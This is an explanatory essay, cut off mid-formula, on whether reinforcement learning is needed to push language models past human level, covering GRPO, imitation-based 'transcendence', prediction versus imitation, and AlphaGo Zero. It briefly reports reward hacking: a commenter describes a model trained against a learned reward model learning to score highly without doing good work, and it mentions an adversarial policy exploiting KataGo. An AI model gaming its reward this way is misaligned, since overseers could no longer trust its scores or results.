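# Is reinforcement learning needed to take AI above human level, and can it improve a model's picture of the world?

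## The two ways of training, and what "above human level" means

A large language model is a neural network that reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next token of a very large body of text, most of it written by people, which produces a base model. They then usually apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure makes successful attempts more likely. Researchers disagree about what RL can do. Some think only RL can take a model past the people whose text it learned to predict. Others think models learn so little from RL per unit of computation that it can hardly improve what they know about how the world works. Both claims could be true, in which case progress beyond human level would be slow and require a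 lot of computation.

At the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2016, Yann LeCun compared intelligence to a cake: unsupervised learning, which includes next-token prediction, was the bulk of it, supervised learning was the icing, and RL was the cherry. Lambert retells the comparison in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, and argues that RL has since become an essential part of how companies train their leading models. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord writes that progress from 2018 to 2023 came largely from bigger pretraining runs, which grew by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4, and that companies have since turned to large amounts of RL on top of a pretrained model. LeCun may still be right that most of the learning is unsupervised, because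 RL could be essential even if it accounts for only a small part of what a model learns.

The answer matters for forecasting whether the computing power now going into RL will take systems past human abilities at anything like the pace that larger pretraining runs once set. It also matters for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, because it bears on how far a system can get by imitation alone. Starting from imitation of humans might keep a system's goals human-like even after RL, an argument that came up in the 2026 debate over *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*.

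### Learning to predict

Take the sentence "The glass fell and broke." The model reads "The" and spreads its probability over everything that might follow. Suppose it gives "glass" a probability of 1/1024. Given "The glass", it puts 1/64 on "fell"; given "The glass fell", it puts 1/8 on "and"; and with those four words before it, it puts 1/4 on "broke". (The numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy.) The loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. In base 2 the four losses are 10, 6, 3 and 2 bits, which makes 21 bits for the sentence, or 5.25 per predicted token. In general, for a text with $T$ predicted tokens,

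$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters, $x_t$ for the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ for everything before it. The training program works out how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss, and shifts all of them slightly in the direction that lowers it. If "broke" rises from 1/4 to 1/2, its loss falls from 2 bits to 1. Nobody tells the network that glass is brittle, but a network that somehow encodes this fact will lose fewer bits here and on a great many similar sentences.

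Averaged over all the text, this loss is the cross-entropy between the text and the model, and it is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. If half of all texts that begin "The glass fell and" continue with "broke", a quarter with "shattered" and a quarter with "bounced", then the best possible model assigns those probabilities and still has an average loss of 1.5 bits. Likewise, if one author in ten gets a certain sum wrong in the same way, the loss is lowest when the model gives that wrong answer a probability of one in ten. The formula has no term for truth or skill, which is why people suspect that a model trained this way can be no better than its sources.

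Supervised fine-tuning applies the same loss to a smaller set of chosen example answers. Pretraining on human text and supervised fine-tuning are both imitation learning, because the model learns to reproduce text that someone else produced.

### Learning from reward

In RL, the model writes the text itself. Lambert gives the example of finding the sum of all prime numbers below 20. A short program can extract the final number from the model's response and compare it with the correct answer, 77. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Practitioners call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

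One training step might go as follows. The model makes eight complete attempts, known as rollouts, with some randomness in the choice of each token so that the attempts differ. Two arrive at 77. Three count 1 as a prime and get 78, two forget the number 2 and get 75, and one stops at 17 and gets 58. The rewards are therefore two ones and six zeros, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group average, divided by the standard deviation:

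$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, while $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards across all $G$ rollouts in the group. The two correct rollouts get an advantage of about +1.73 and the six wrong ones about −0.58. The program then adjusts the parameters so that every token in the correct rollouts becomes somewhat more likely in its context and every token in the wrong ones somewhat less likely. In symbols, this is the policy gradient:

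$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})\right].$$

$J$ is the quantity that training is meant to increase, $q$ is the question, $o_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of rollout $i$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over questions and rollouts. $\pi_\theta$ is the same network as before, now called the "policy" because its probabilities determine what it does. Moving the parameters along the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta$ for a token makes that token more likely. The advantage determines how far to move them, and whether to move along the gradient or against it.

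The group comparison is the defining feature of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a now common variant introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024). An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network of similar size to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the group's average reward instead. This saves memory but requires many attempts per question. *DeepSeekMath* used 64. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used 16 for each of 32 questions, or 512 attempts per update.

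GRPO also adds two restraints to the bare formula. The first applies to the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability when the model produced the rollout. Once this ratio rises above $1+\epsilon$ for a rewarded token, or falls below $1-\epsilon$ for a penalised one, moving it further no longer improves the training objective. The second is a penalty on drifting away from a reference copy of the model (the "KL" term in the papers). Both can be loose in practice. DeepSeek-AI set $\epsilon$ to 10 in the first RL stage of its R1 model, which let a token's probability grow elevenfold before the limit applied. Shao and colleagues had given the drift penalty a weight of 0.04. For R1-Zero, a related model that went straight from pretraining to RL, DeepSeek-AI cut the weight to 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps. *Implicit Hierarchical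 GRPO* (2026) omits the penalty. Developers therefore choose how closely RL keeps a model tied to human imitation, and they have been willing to make that tie very weak.

Shao and colleagues also show that supervised fine-tuning and RL fit one gradient formula. Both add up the directions of parameter change that make each token more likely, but they use different text and weight it differently. Supervised fine-tuning uses text that people selected and gives every token a weight of 1. GRPO uses text that the model has just produced and weights it by the advantage, which can be negative. In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, the researcher Jason Wei argues that once imitation has brought a model to the point where it sometimes succeeds, the model does better to learn from its own attempts, because its strengths differ from those of people.

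If all eight rollouts had failed, every reward would equal the average, so every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem. The same would be true if all eight had succeeded.

### Which humans?

"Above human level" can mean at least three different things, and a good deal of the argument over RL comes from sliding between them.

The weakest sense of "above human level" is *better than the typical author of the training data*. R1-Zero is an example. DeepSeek-AI reports that during RL the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and that it reached 86.7% when the answer was chosen by a vote among several attempts. DeepSeek-AI notes that this is well above the average of the human competitors, and most people who write on the internet would not come close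 to that average. But the comparison doesn't show how the model would do against the best competitors.

*Better than the best individual at a task* is a much higher bar, and it is what people usually mean when they call a chess or Go program superhuman. Even by this standard, whether a program is superhuman depends on the task and how it is tested. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, Gleave (2023) describes how he and his colleagues trained an opponent to play KataGo, a superhuman Go program, using less than 14% of KataGo's training compute. The opponent won 97% of its games by exploiting KataGo's weaknesses. Breadth also complicates the comparison. A comment on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* points out that a model that has absorbed the expertise of many fields can outdo any particular human without any new insight. It need not beat any specialist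 at the specialist's own work.

The strongest meaning is *beyond what people have achieved together*. Examples would be a proof that no mathematician has found or a working design that no engineering team has managed. This standard includes centuries of accumulated work and the division of labour, so a system could beat every individual at a timed test and still fall short of it. A system might also contribute one new result in mathematics while remaining bad at things most adults do easily.

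Claims about a ceiling on imitation depend on which meaning of "above human level" is used. A model that averages out the careless errors of a thousand mediocre solvers may well beat the typical one. It is harder to know whether it could also beat the best of them, and evidence that it beats the typical solver does little to answer that.

### World model and policy

The second half of the dispute is about what a model knows rather than how well it performs. A world model here means whatever a model has learned that lets it predict what happens next, including the results of its own actions. A policy determines what to do. For example, the world model predicts that a glass will break if pushed off a table, and the policy determines whether to push it. In the usual notation, a world model estimates $p(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability of a next situation $s'$ given the present situation $s$ and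 an action $a$, while a policy gives $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in situation $s$.

A language model uses the same parameters to predict and to act. They produce one distribution over tokens, which works as a prediction when the text describes events and as a policy when the tokens are a command to a computer or the next line of a proof. An RL update can therefore improve the model's choice of actions while leaving its predictions unchanged, improving them too, or making them worse. A higher score on the rewarded task doesn't show which of these happened. In the GRPO step above, the reward depends only on whether the final number is 77, not on any prediction about the world.

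The term "world model" is contested. In *Thoughts on Sutton*, a response to the RL pioneer Richard Sutton, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel grants that developers do not specifically train language models to predict the effects of their own actions. But he argues that these models have plainly developed a deep representation of the world, and that refusing to call it a world model defines the term by the process someone thinks is needed to build one. Defining a world model by what it predicts avoids that problem and lets experiments address the question. This definition also allows for Sutton's point, since a model could be excellent at predicting what people write about glasses but poor at predicting what its own next command will do.

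### The disagreement in brief

In a 2023 article published by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, Gleave rated imitation learning as one of the less dangerous ways to train AI, because a system trained to match demonstrations has little to exploit. But he added that imitation learning "maxes out at around human performance". He qualified this in a footnote, saying that cleaning up errors in the demonstrations could bring modest gains and that a sufficiently capable system might generalise a little beyond the human range.

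In the comments, a participant defending the article described what would follow. Suppose developers want a model to do much better than people at some task. The base model could learn this, but its existing abilities don't exceed those of the best humans in its training data, so the developers must run RL for many more steps. Fresh human judgments for all those steps would cost too much, so the developers train a second model to predict the judgments and use its scores as the reward. The first model then learns to get high scores without doing good work.

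The reply questioned the premise on the grounds that a system probably has to be smarter than those humans to model them sufficiently well. If so, the base model already has superhuman ability, and a light round of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which mostly draws out one particular persona, could be enough to reach superhuman performance.

The reply depends heavily on the phrase "sufficiently well". A perfect predictor of expert writing would need remarkable abilities, but real models are imperfect predictors, and the reply gives no reason to think that they surpass the experts before further training stops helping. The defender's premise is no better supported. It treats the best human in the data as a ceiling, although the training loss rewards better prediction at every level of ability. DeepSeek-AI takes the defender's side in explaining its choice of method, and describes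 models that replicate human reasoning as "inherently capped" by the examples people provide. R1-Zero's exam results show that RL raised performance a great deal, but not that imitation couldn't have reached the same level.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has argued since about 2020 that RL is necessary for powerful capabilities and that self-supervised learning, which includes pretraining, is not enough. In a 2025 discussion he gave the example of an AI that thinks up an innovative business, founds it and builds it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help. His opponent suggested replacing RL by using the same scoring rule RL would use to label a large collection of episodes as good or bad, training the model to predict them, and then asking it only for good ones. Byrnes answered that no such collection exists for a plan nobody has tried.

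This reply is strong when the goal lies beyond everything people have done, but weaker when good examples exist or some other process can generate them. For example, Byrnes had offered a newly invented chess variant as a challenge that only RL could meet. Another participant pointed out that an old-fashioned search program with edited rules would probably play it at a superhuman level, and Byrnes conceded that the example was a bad one. He can also hold his view without crediting RL for what present models can do. In 2026, he argued in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* that most of their ability still comes from imitation.

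## How a model trained only to predict can surpass the people it learned from

A model that matched its training text perfectly would make human mistakes as often as humans do. Developers can still get better-than-human work from such a model without giving it any reward. How much better the work is depends on the method, and some methods beat the typical author without coming near the best authors.

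### Averaging out mistakes

Suppose eleven judges answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever at least six of them are, which has probability

$$\sum_{k=6}^{11}\binom{11}{k}\,0.6^k\,0.4^{11-k}\approx 0.753.$$

The vote is therefore right about 75% of the time, although no judge does better than 60%.

Shared errors shrink or remove this gain. If all eleven learned from the same faulty textbook and always agree, the majority is right 60% of the time, the same as each judge. More realistically, they share only some errors. Suppose each judge gets 80% right on the half of the questions that are straightforward, and 40% right on the other half, which invite a common misconception. Each judge still averages 60%. The majority is now right on about 99% of the straightforward questions and 25% of the misleading ones,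 or 62% overall, because voting favors the more popular answer whether or not it is correct.

Developers can take this kind of vote using a language model's own probabilities. If 60% of authors answer "yes" and the rest answer "no", an accurate model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, and answers sampled from it are, on average, as accurate as the authors' answers. But developers can lower the sampling temperature, $\tau$. The usual method raises every probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At $\tau = 1$ the split stays at 60/40. At $\tau = 0.5$ it becomes 69/31, and at $\tau = 0.1$ it becomes 98/2. Near zero, the model almost always gives the most common answer.

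Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that a model can't beat the best expert by matching its training data exactly, if every expert answers the same range of questions and the data draw on all of them equally. Such a model's score is the average of the experts' scores, which can't be higher than the best one. But if always choosing the most likely answer would beat the best expert, sampling at any low enough temperature will too.

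Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess, using a database of about a billion games that people played on the website Lichess in 2023. They trained three networks of 50 million parameters each to predict the next character in a written record of a game. The first network saw only games by players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. None received the rules, the players' ratings or a picture of the board. The researchers then rated each network over 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish at three strengths, and counted a game as lost if the network did not produce a legal move in five tries.

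At a temperature of 0.001, the first two networks played at a rating of around 1500. One of them had been trained only on games by players rated 1000 or below, and under the usual rating formula, a player with a 500-point lead should score about 95% of the available points. At a temperature of 1, the advantage disappeared. Much of the gain came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the first network's estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points for the average move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the explanation that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and that different players blunder in different ways.

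The third network did not surpass the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because its data were less varied. In positions common enough to compare, players' choices of move were most diverse in the set capped at 1000 and least diverse in the third network's set, capped at 1500. They propose that a 1000-rated player plays like a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player does not play like an error-prone 2000-rated player. This is plausible, but three datasets can't rule out other causes. For example, a small network that isn't given the board position may be unable to play much above 1500.

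The first two networks beat even the best player in their data, but only because the researchers had excluded strong players. A rating of 1500 is far below master level. For averaging to produce play above the best humans, those humans' errors would have to cancel out, and the third network's results give some reason to doubt that they do. Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of a human expert.

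Averaging can still make a model much more accurate than its sources when their errors are scattered. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a network of facts about invented people and places, and simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. They then fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on ten million paragraphs by these experts. With 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at zero temperature. Each expert was usually wrong, but their wrong answers varied, so the right answer was often the most common.

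### Pooling what no single person knows

People tend to write about what they know, so a model can beat every one of its sources even at a temperature of 1. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 30% of medical questions correctly, and a doctor does the reverse. On an equal mix of questions, each scores 60%. If the lawyer writes 80% of the text about law and the doctor writes 80% of the text about medicine, a model that answers in proportion to this text is right 78% of the time in both fields ($0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3$). Its score would be 60% if both wrote equally about the two fields, and 42% if each wrote 80% of the text about the other's field.

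For two experts $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues show that a model of this kind can beat both only if

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[(r_x(a)-r_x(b))\,(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x))\big]>0,$$

where $r_x(a)$ is how well $a$ answers question $x$ and $g(a \mid x)$ is the share of text on $x$ that $a$ wrote. In words, whoever knows more about a subject must tend to write more about it. In their simulation, a model came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, provided that there were enough experts and that they mostly kept to their own subjects. This works despite shared misconceptions, which averaging cannot fix.

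The condition fails for some subjects. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, points out that an imitator will answer questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about astrology like an astrologer. He expects worse answers on subjects where the people who talk the most are the least accurate, such as conspiracy theories.

In the examples so far, at least one person already knew each answer. A harder test is whether a model can combine facts from different people to answer a question that none of them could. Abreu and colleagues split the two facts needed to answer such a question between simulated experts. For example, one expert might know where a person was born and another who governs that place. They trained a model with a billion parameters on the separate facts, along with 80,000 examples of combinations that a single expert did know. The model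 correctly answered 34% of the questions that crossed between experts, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut based on which words occur together. Its accuracy rose above 60% when it could first write down the intermediate fact, which divides the question into two easy ones, each of which some expert could have answered.

Pooling people's knowledge can easily produce a system with broader knowledge than any individual, and the system can answer some questions that no individual could. It is much less clear that it can exceed what people can do together, since the simulated experts could have answered the questions that required their combined knowledge by talking to one another. Their world was also entirely artificial, and Abreu and colleagues say their framework leaves out the discovery of new skills.

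Cunningham proposes a demanding test, which is whether a model can answer each question better than the human who is best at that question. He argues that imitators can easily pass weaker tests by reducing noise and combining expertise, but that passing this one requires more, such as filling the gaps between what different people know. When he wrote, he had no clear example of a question that a language model could answer and no human could. His nearest case was GPT-3, which wrote fairly good Catalan although only 0.02% of its training text was Catalan. He infers that it could answer questions in Catalan that no Catalan speaker could. This is weak evidence, because many Catalan speakers also read other languages.

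### Why predicting can be harder than writing

Averaging and pooling both rely on what the people who wrote the training text knew. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI safety writer Yudkowsky (2023) makes the more ambitious argument that the training task itself, predicting text, can take more intelligence than writing the text.

One of Yudkowsky's examples is a list in which each entry gives the product of two prime numbers and then the two primes. Whoever wrote "8633, 89, 97" only had to multiply. But a model reads from left to right, so to predict "89" it has to factor 8633. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the 24 primes that could be the smaller factor has a loss of about 4.6 bits, while a model that can factor the number has a loss of zero. With primes hundreds of digits long, multiplying is still easy, but nobody knows a practical way to factor the product.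 His second example uses hashes, which are codes that are easy to compute from a text and practically impossible to reverse. If a web page gives the hash before the text, predicting the text perfectly would require reversing the hash.

He also gives the example of a scientific paper's results section, which depends on what happened in the experiment and which perhaps no human could have predicted. Similarly, a person makes a mistake without trying, but predicting that exact mistake requires knowing a great deal about the person. The loss therefore doesn't stop falling when a model becomes as capable as the people who wrote its training text.

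The usual objection is that training on a hard task doesn't necessarily produce a capable model. A comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* gives the example of rock-paper-scissors where each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption. A network trained on this game would probably just win a third of the time, and the difficulty of perfect play would be no reason to call it brilliant. Another commenter, on LessWrong, sees no reason to think that current architectures could become nearly perfect predictors with any realistic size or amount of data. A defender replies that Yudkowsky never claimed they would, and that he was answering people who thought imitating human text made superhuman ability impossible.

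Yudkowsky is right on that narrower point, but his examples differ in how relevant they are to real training. Training makes small changes that each reduce the loss a little. Partly understanding a good hash function doesn't help a model predict the text that was hashed, so training can't build that understanding step by step. In cell biology, though, even a partial understanding makes the results of papers somewhat easier to predict. If prediction leads to superhuman ability, it is more likely to do so through subjects like cell biology. Even there, the incentive is weakened because the loss counts every token equally and few tokens depend on an experiment's outcome.

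Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, accepts that a good enough predictor would become much smarter than a human. In his reply to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, he asks where a model's useful thinking comes from before that point. A model could predict the outcome of a news story directly, or it could predict the steps a person would take to reason about the outcome. If the second method gives better answers, much of the model's ability comes from copying reasoning steps that humans have already worked out. He thinks each method has some advantages, but that copying human steps is more useful for most economically valuable tasks. He also expects AI to transform the world well before models reach the limit Yudkowsky describes, so he regards the source of their ability as an empirical question.

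One commenter argued that a model trained only on human chess games would play like a human, however large it was, and would lose badly to Stockfish. Another replied that texts often give the outcome before the events. If game records name the winner before the moves, a user can write "White wins" at the top and ask the model to continue, and a good enough predictor would then play at a superhuman level.

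The effect of such a label follows from Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{move}\mid\text{win})=\frac{P(\text{move})\,P(\text{win}\mid\text{move})}{P(\text{win})}.$$

Suppose that 20% of players find the best move in some position and go on to win 70% of the time, while the other 80% play an ordinary move and win 45% of the time. Half of all these games are wins, and the best move appears in 28% of the wins. Asking the model for a win therefore raises the probability of the best move from 20% to 28%. Over a whole game, many such improvements could add up to much stronger play. But humans also chose all the later moves in these games, so a move that only a superhuman player could follow up correctly might have a low winning percentage. Asking for a win would then make the model less likely to play it.

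Cunningham also notes that people can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have produced. If a model learns to predict their judgments accurately, a program can search through many candidates for the one with the highest predicted score. He suggests that image generators work in roughly this way, since they are far better than people at making pictures but only about as good at recognising what is in one. The predicted score works much like a reward, even if nobody uses it to update the model. There is again a danger that the search will find an answer that scores well but isn't good.

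### Learning from measurements

The worry about a human ceiling applies less to data that come from nature. Cunningham imagines a language model whose training text includes many astronomical records with a cycle that no astronomer has noticed. If a user asks where Venus will be on a certain date, the model may answer as an astronomer would. If the user instead writes the beginning of an observation report for that date and lets the model complete it, the model may use the hidden cycle and give a more accurate position. If the user asks whether there is a cycle, the model may still answer no, because an astronomer would.

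This example is hypothetical, but simpler models have long beaten experts by learning from outcomes. Cunningham cites research going back to the 1950s in which linear regression made better clinical judgments than experts when both worked from a few pieces of information. Such a regression learns from what happened to the patients, so it doesn't need to copy doctors.

The best-known modern cases are models of proteins and the weather. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, using shapes that laboratories had measured. For many proteins its predictions are close to experimental accuracy, which no person could achieve by studying the sequence. GraphCast, from the same company, learned from decades of weather records to predict how the atmosphere changes, and in its developers' tests it beat the leading physics-based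 forecasting system on most measures. (Chess networks that learn from an engine's evaluations are a related case, with a search program in place of nature.)

These systems surpass what people had achieved together, though on narrow tasks, and they were trained mainly by supervised prediction. They show that superhuman performance doesn't always require reward, but not that imitating people is enough, because they learned to predict measurements rather than human answers. A language model's training data contain both. How far it could get by learning from the measurements depends on whether people have recorded enough relevant outcomes. Laboratories have measured a great many proteins, but nobody has comparable data on the outcomes of untried plans.

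### Speed and numbers

An imitator could also surpass people through speed and numbers, without doing any single task better than they do. *Just Imitate Humans?*, a forum post, proposes recording how a group of people at a keyboard respond to images, videos and other material, and training a model to act as they would. Developers could then run many copies of the model, each much faster than a human thinks. A thousand copies of a competent engineer, each working ten times as fast as the original, would do 10,000 engineer-years of work per year if they could divide the work without losing efficiency.

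This could in principle reach the highest standard, since most of what people have achieved together was done by ordinarily capable people over a long time. But the model would have to keep imitating them accurately over long projects. A LessWrong commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, explaining an argument of Yann LeCun's, says that a model learns to continue text by humans, but when it writes at length it must continue its own. If it wrongly writes that a chess queen has been captured, it continues as if that were true, and the text becomes less and less like its training data. If 1% of steps contain an error that ruins the project unless it is fixed, and the model fixes none, only 37% of 100-step projects succeed. If it fixes nine out of ten, 90% succeed. Other commenters answered that people also make mistakes and fix them, so the argument depends on how well models can correct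 themselves.

Copies also add less if they can't learn on the job. Human engineers doing ten thousand engineer-years of work would learn a great deal along the way, including things that nobody knew at the start.

### The case for a ceiling

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative article, Ord accepts that language models can surpass people at certain tasks, but he expects their progress to slow near the top of the human range, where they run out of better human methods to copy. He compares them to a poor country that grows quickly while it adopts methods from richer ones, and more slowly once it has to invent its own.

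The evidence on averaging is consistent with the slow-down Ord expects. Weak players are numerous and make many different mistakes, so a model can learn a lot from them collectively. There are fewer top players, and they may make more of the same mistakes. The chess network whose training data included the strongest players was also the one that failed to surpass them. But that was a small experiment on amateurs, and Ord's expectation is a judgment, not a measurement. His reasoning also applies mainly to skill in a single field. A model can keep gaining from pooling knowledge across fields after it has matched the best people in each, and measurements remain just as informative after a model passes the human level. Progress from imitation may therefore slow sharply in mathematics or programming while prediction continues to improve in fields with plenty of natural data.

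Steven Byrnes makes a more fundamental objection in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. When people work on something new for months, their brains change, and they can think thoughts they couldn't have had at the start. A language model's parameters (its "weights") stay fixed after training. To imitate a person who is learning, the model would have to reproduce, in its temporary internal activity, the effect of a learning process that updates its own parameters over millions of steps. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to find out what such a process produces is to run it. Developers could do this with a program that keeps updating the model's weights, but then the learning would come from that program rather than from imitation.

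Byrnes imagines developers training a model on text from which they have removed all linear algebra and everything that depends on it. They then put linear algebra textbooks in its prompt and ask it difficult questions that go beyond those books. He strongly predicts that the model would fail. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires knowing what a matrix is. Within a single pass through the network, which produces one token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so the number of layers limits how many new ideas the model can build on top of one another. On the next pass it starts again with the same weights. A human student who spent weeks with the books would start each day already understanding some of the ideas.

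The main reply in that discussion is that a model can write notes. It can put the results from its late layers into words, which its early layers can then process on the next pass. The model also keeps stored internal results for all the earlier text, which could partly substitute for changed weights. Byrnes answers that if no textbook can explain eigenvectors to this model within one pass, then no notes can either, whoever writes them. His critic doubts that such notes are impossible, since a model might learn to write explanations that suit its own early layers particularly well, and to try a different one when the first fails. The critic concedes that current models are bad at this, and that training them to do it by RL would be quite inefficient.

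Byrnes's point about layers seems right for a single pass, but his argument also depends on the claim that no sequence of notes can overcome that limit. That claim is empirical, and nobody had run the experiment when he made it. He cites indirect evidence: companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, models get confused by unusual private codebases, and mathematicians had not seen models produce useful new concepts. This evidence fits both his view and the milder view that models learn from their prompts, but do it badly. The models had also been through RL as well as pretraining, so their failures don't show the limits of imitation alone.

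Another participant mentions Doc-to-LoRA, a method that Sakana published in February 2026. It uses a second network to turn a document directly into a small change to a model's weights. Byrnes doesn't count this as continual learning in his sense, but it makes it harder to infer what a complete AI system can do from the fact that a model's weights are fixed. His critic also argues that automating AI research might need little of the deep learning Byrnes has in mind, because the field's basic concepts are already in the training data. If so, an imitator could do a lot of new work before it ran out of human ideas to build on.

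Even if Byrnes is right, his argument doesn't support the kind of RL that companies now use. He applies the same argument to RL with verifiable rewards, because a model that has finished that training also has fixed weights and would be in the same position when given the same textbooks.

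## How RL took game-playing programs past human players

The clearest evidence that reward can take a system past the best humans comes from board games, and most of it dates from 2015 to 2017. DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, built a series of programs for Go, in which two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. The early programs learned from human games before RL, and the last one used no human games, so comparing them gives some idea of what the human data contributed.

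### From human games to self-play

The original AlphaGo had a policy network, which gave each move a probability, and a value network, which estimated who would win. DeepMind first trained the policy network to predict human moves in 30 million positions from an online Go server. It then used policy-gradient reinforcement learning to refine the network in games against earlier versions of itself. The refined network won more than 80% of its games against the version trained only on human moves. The value network learned to predict who would win when the refined network played itself. During a match, AlphaGo combined its networks with a search that looked many moves ahead. It beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016.

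RL contributed to this program mainly through the value network. The supervised network was better than the RL-refined one at choosing which moves to search, so DeepMind kept it for that. The developers suggested this was because human players consider a variety of promising moves, while RL concentrates on a single best move.

AlphaGo Zero started from random parameters and learned only by playing itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that after 36 hours it overtook the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat that version by 100 games to 0. A larger AlphaGo Zero then trained for 40 days on 29 million games. The table gives the ratings from a tournament at five seconds per move. A player rated 200 points higher should win about 75% of the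 time.

| Program | Use of human games | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Supervised learning, then RL | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Supervised learning, then RL | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Supervised learning, then AlphaGo Zero's RL method | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | None | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | None | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Zero dropped human games and also changed the network's design. In a separate test on fixed data, two improvements to the design were each worth about 600 points. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it shared AlphaGo Zero's design and RL method but started from human games and used some hand-made features. It beat top professionals 60–0 in online games, then lost to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11.

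### Better at predicting humans, worse at Go

For a more controlled comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's design to predict the moves in human games, and let it play with a similar search. This network predicted 54.3% of the moves in a set of professional games, while AlphaGo Zero's network predicted only 49.0% after three days of self-play training. Yet AlphaGo Zero had become the stronger player within its first 24 hours of training.

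The two results are compatible because prediction accuracy measures agreement with humans. Suppose that in some position 60% of professionals play one move and 40% play another that wins more often. The best predictor ranks the first move highest, even though the second is the better move to play. If no professional would consider the strongest move, playing it always counts as a prediction error. The supervised network also learned from every human move with equal weight, including moves that lost the game.

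But a stronger program can also play more like a human. The 40-day network was larger and stronger than the three-day one, and it matched professionals' moves more often, 51.3% of the time. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several corner sequences that professionals use, and later preferred variations that were new to professionals. It was slow to learn "ladders", a long capturing pattern that human beginners learn early.

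The self-taught network was also better at predicting who would win professional games. Its mean squared error was 0.177, compared with 0.207 for the supervised network. The paper's table of errors is clear on this, though one sentence in its main text gives the opposite ranking. Here RL produced better predictions as well as better actions, on games unlike any the network had trained on. The comparison somewhat overstates RL's advantage, because the researchers gave outcome prediction only a hundredth of the weight in the supervised network's training, to stop it from memorising results. It also covers only one kind of prediction. AlphaGo Zero didn't have to learn what happens when someone places a stone, because its programmers supplied the rules.

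### How search produces a better teacher

AlphaGo Zero has one network, which takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate $v$ of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Before each move in training, the program runs 1,600 simulations from the current position. At every step of a simulation, it follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

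$Q$ is the average evaluation of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move, $P$ is the probability the network assigns to it, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $c$ is a constant. The second term directs the search towards moves with a high probability but few visits. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages for all the moves that led there.

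Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60%, B 30% and C 10%. The search looks ahead and finds that A leads to an even game, with an average evaluation of 0, while B averages 0.2 and C −0.3. If those averages hold steady and $c$ is 1, the search runs about 114 simulations on A (7% of the total), 1,479 on B (92%) and 7 on C (less than 1%). This turns the network's policy into a better one that gives most of the probability to B instead of A.

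The training program then adjusts the network to reproduce these shares, $\pi$, and to predict the game's actual result, $z$. Apart from a small penalty on large parameters, the loss is

$$l=(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a,$$

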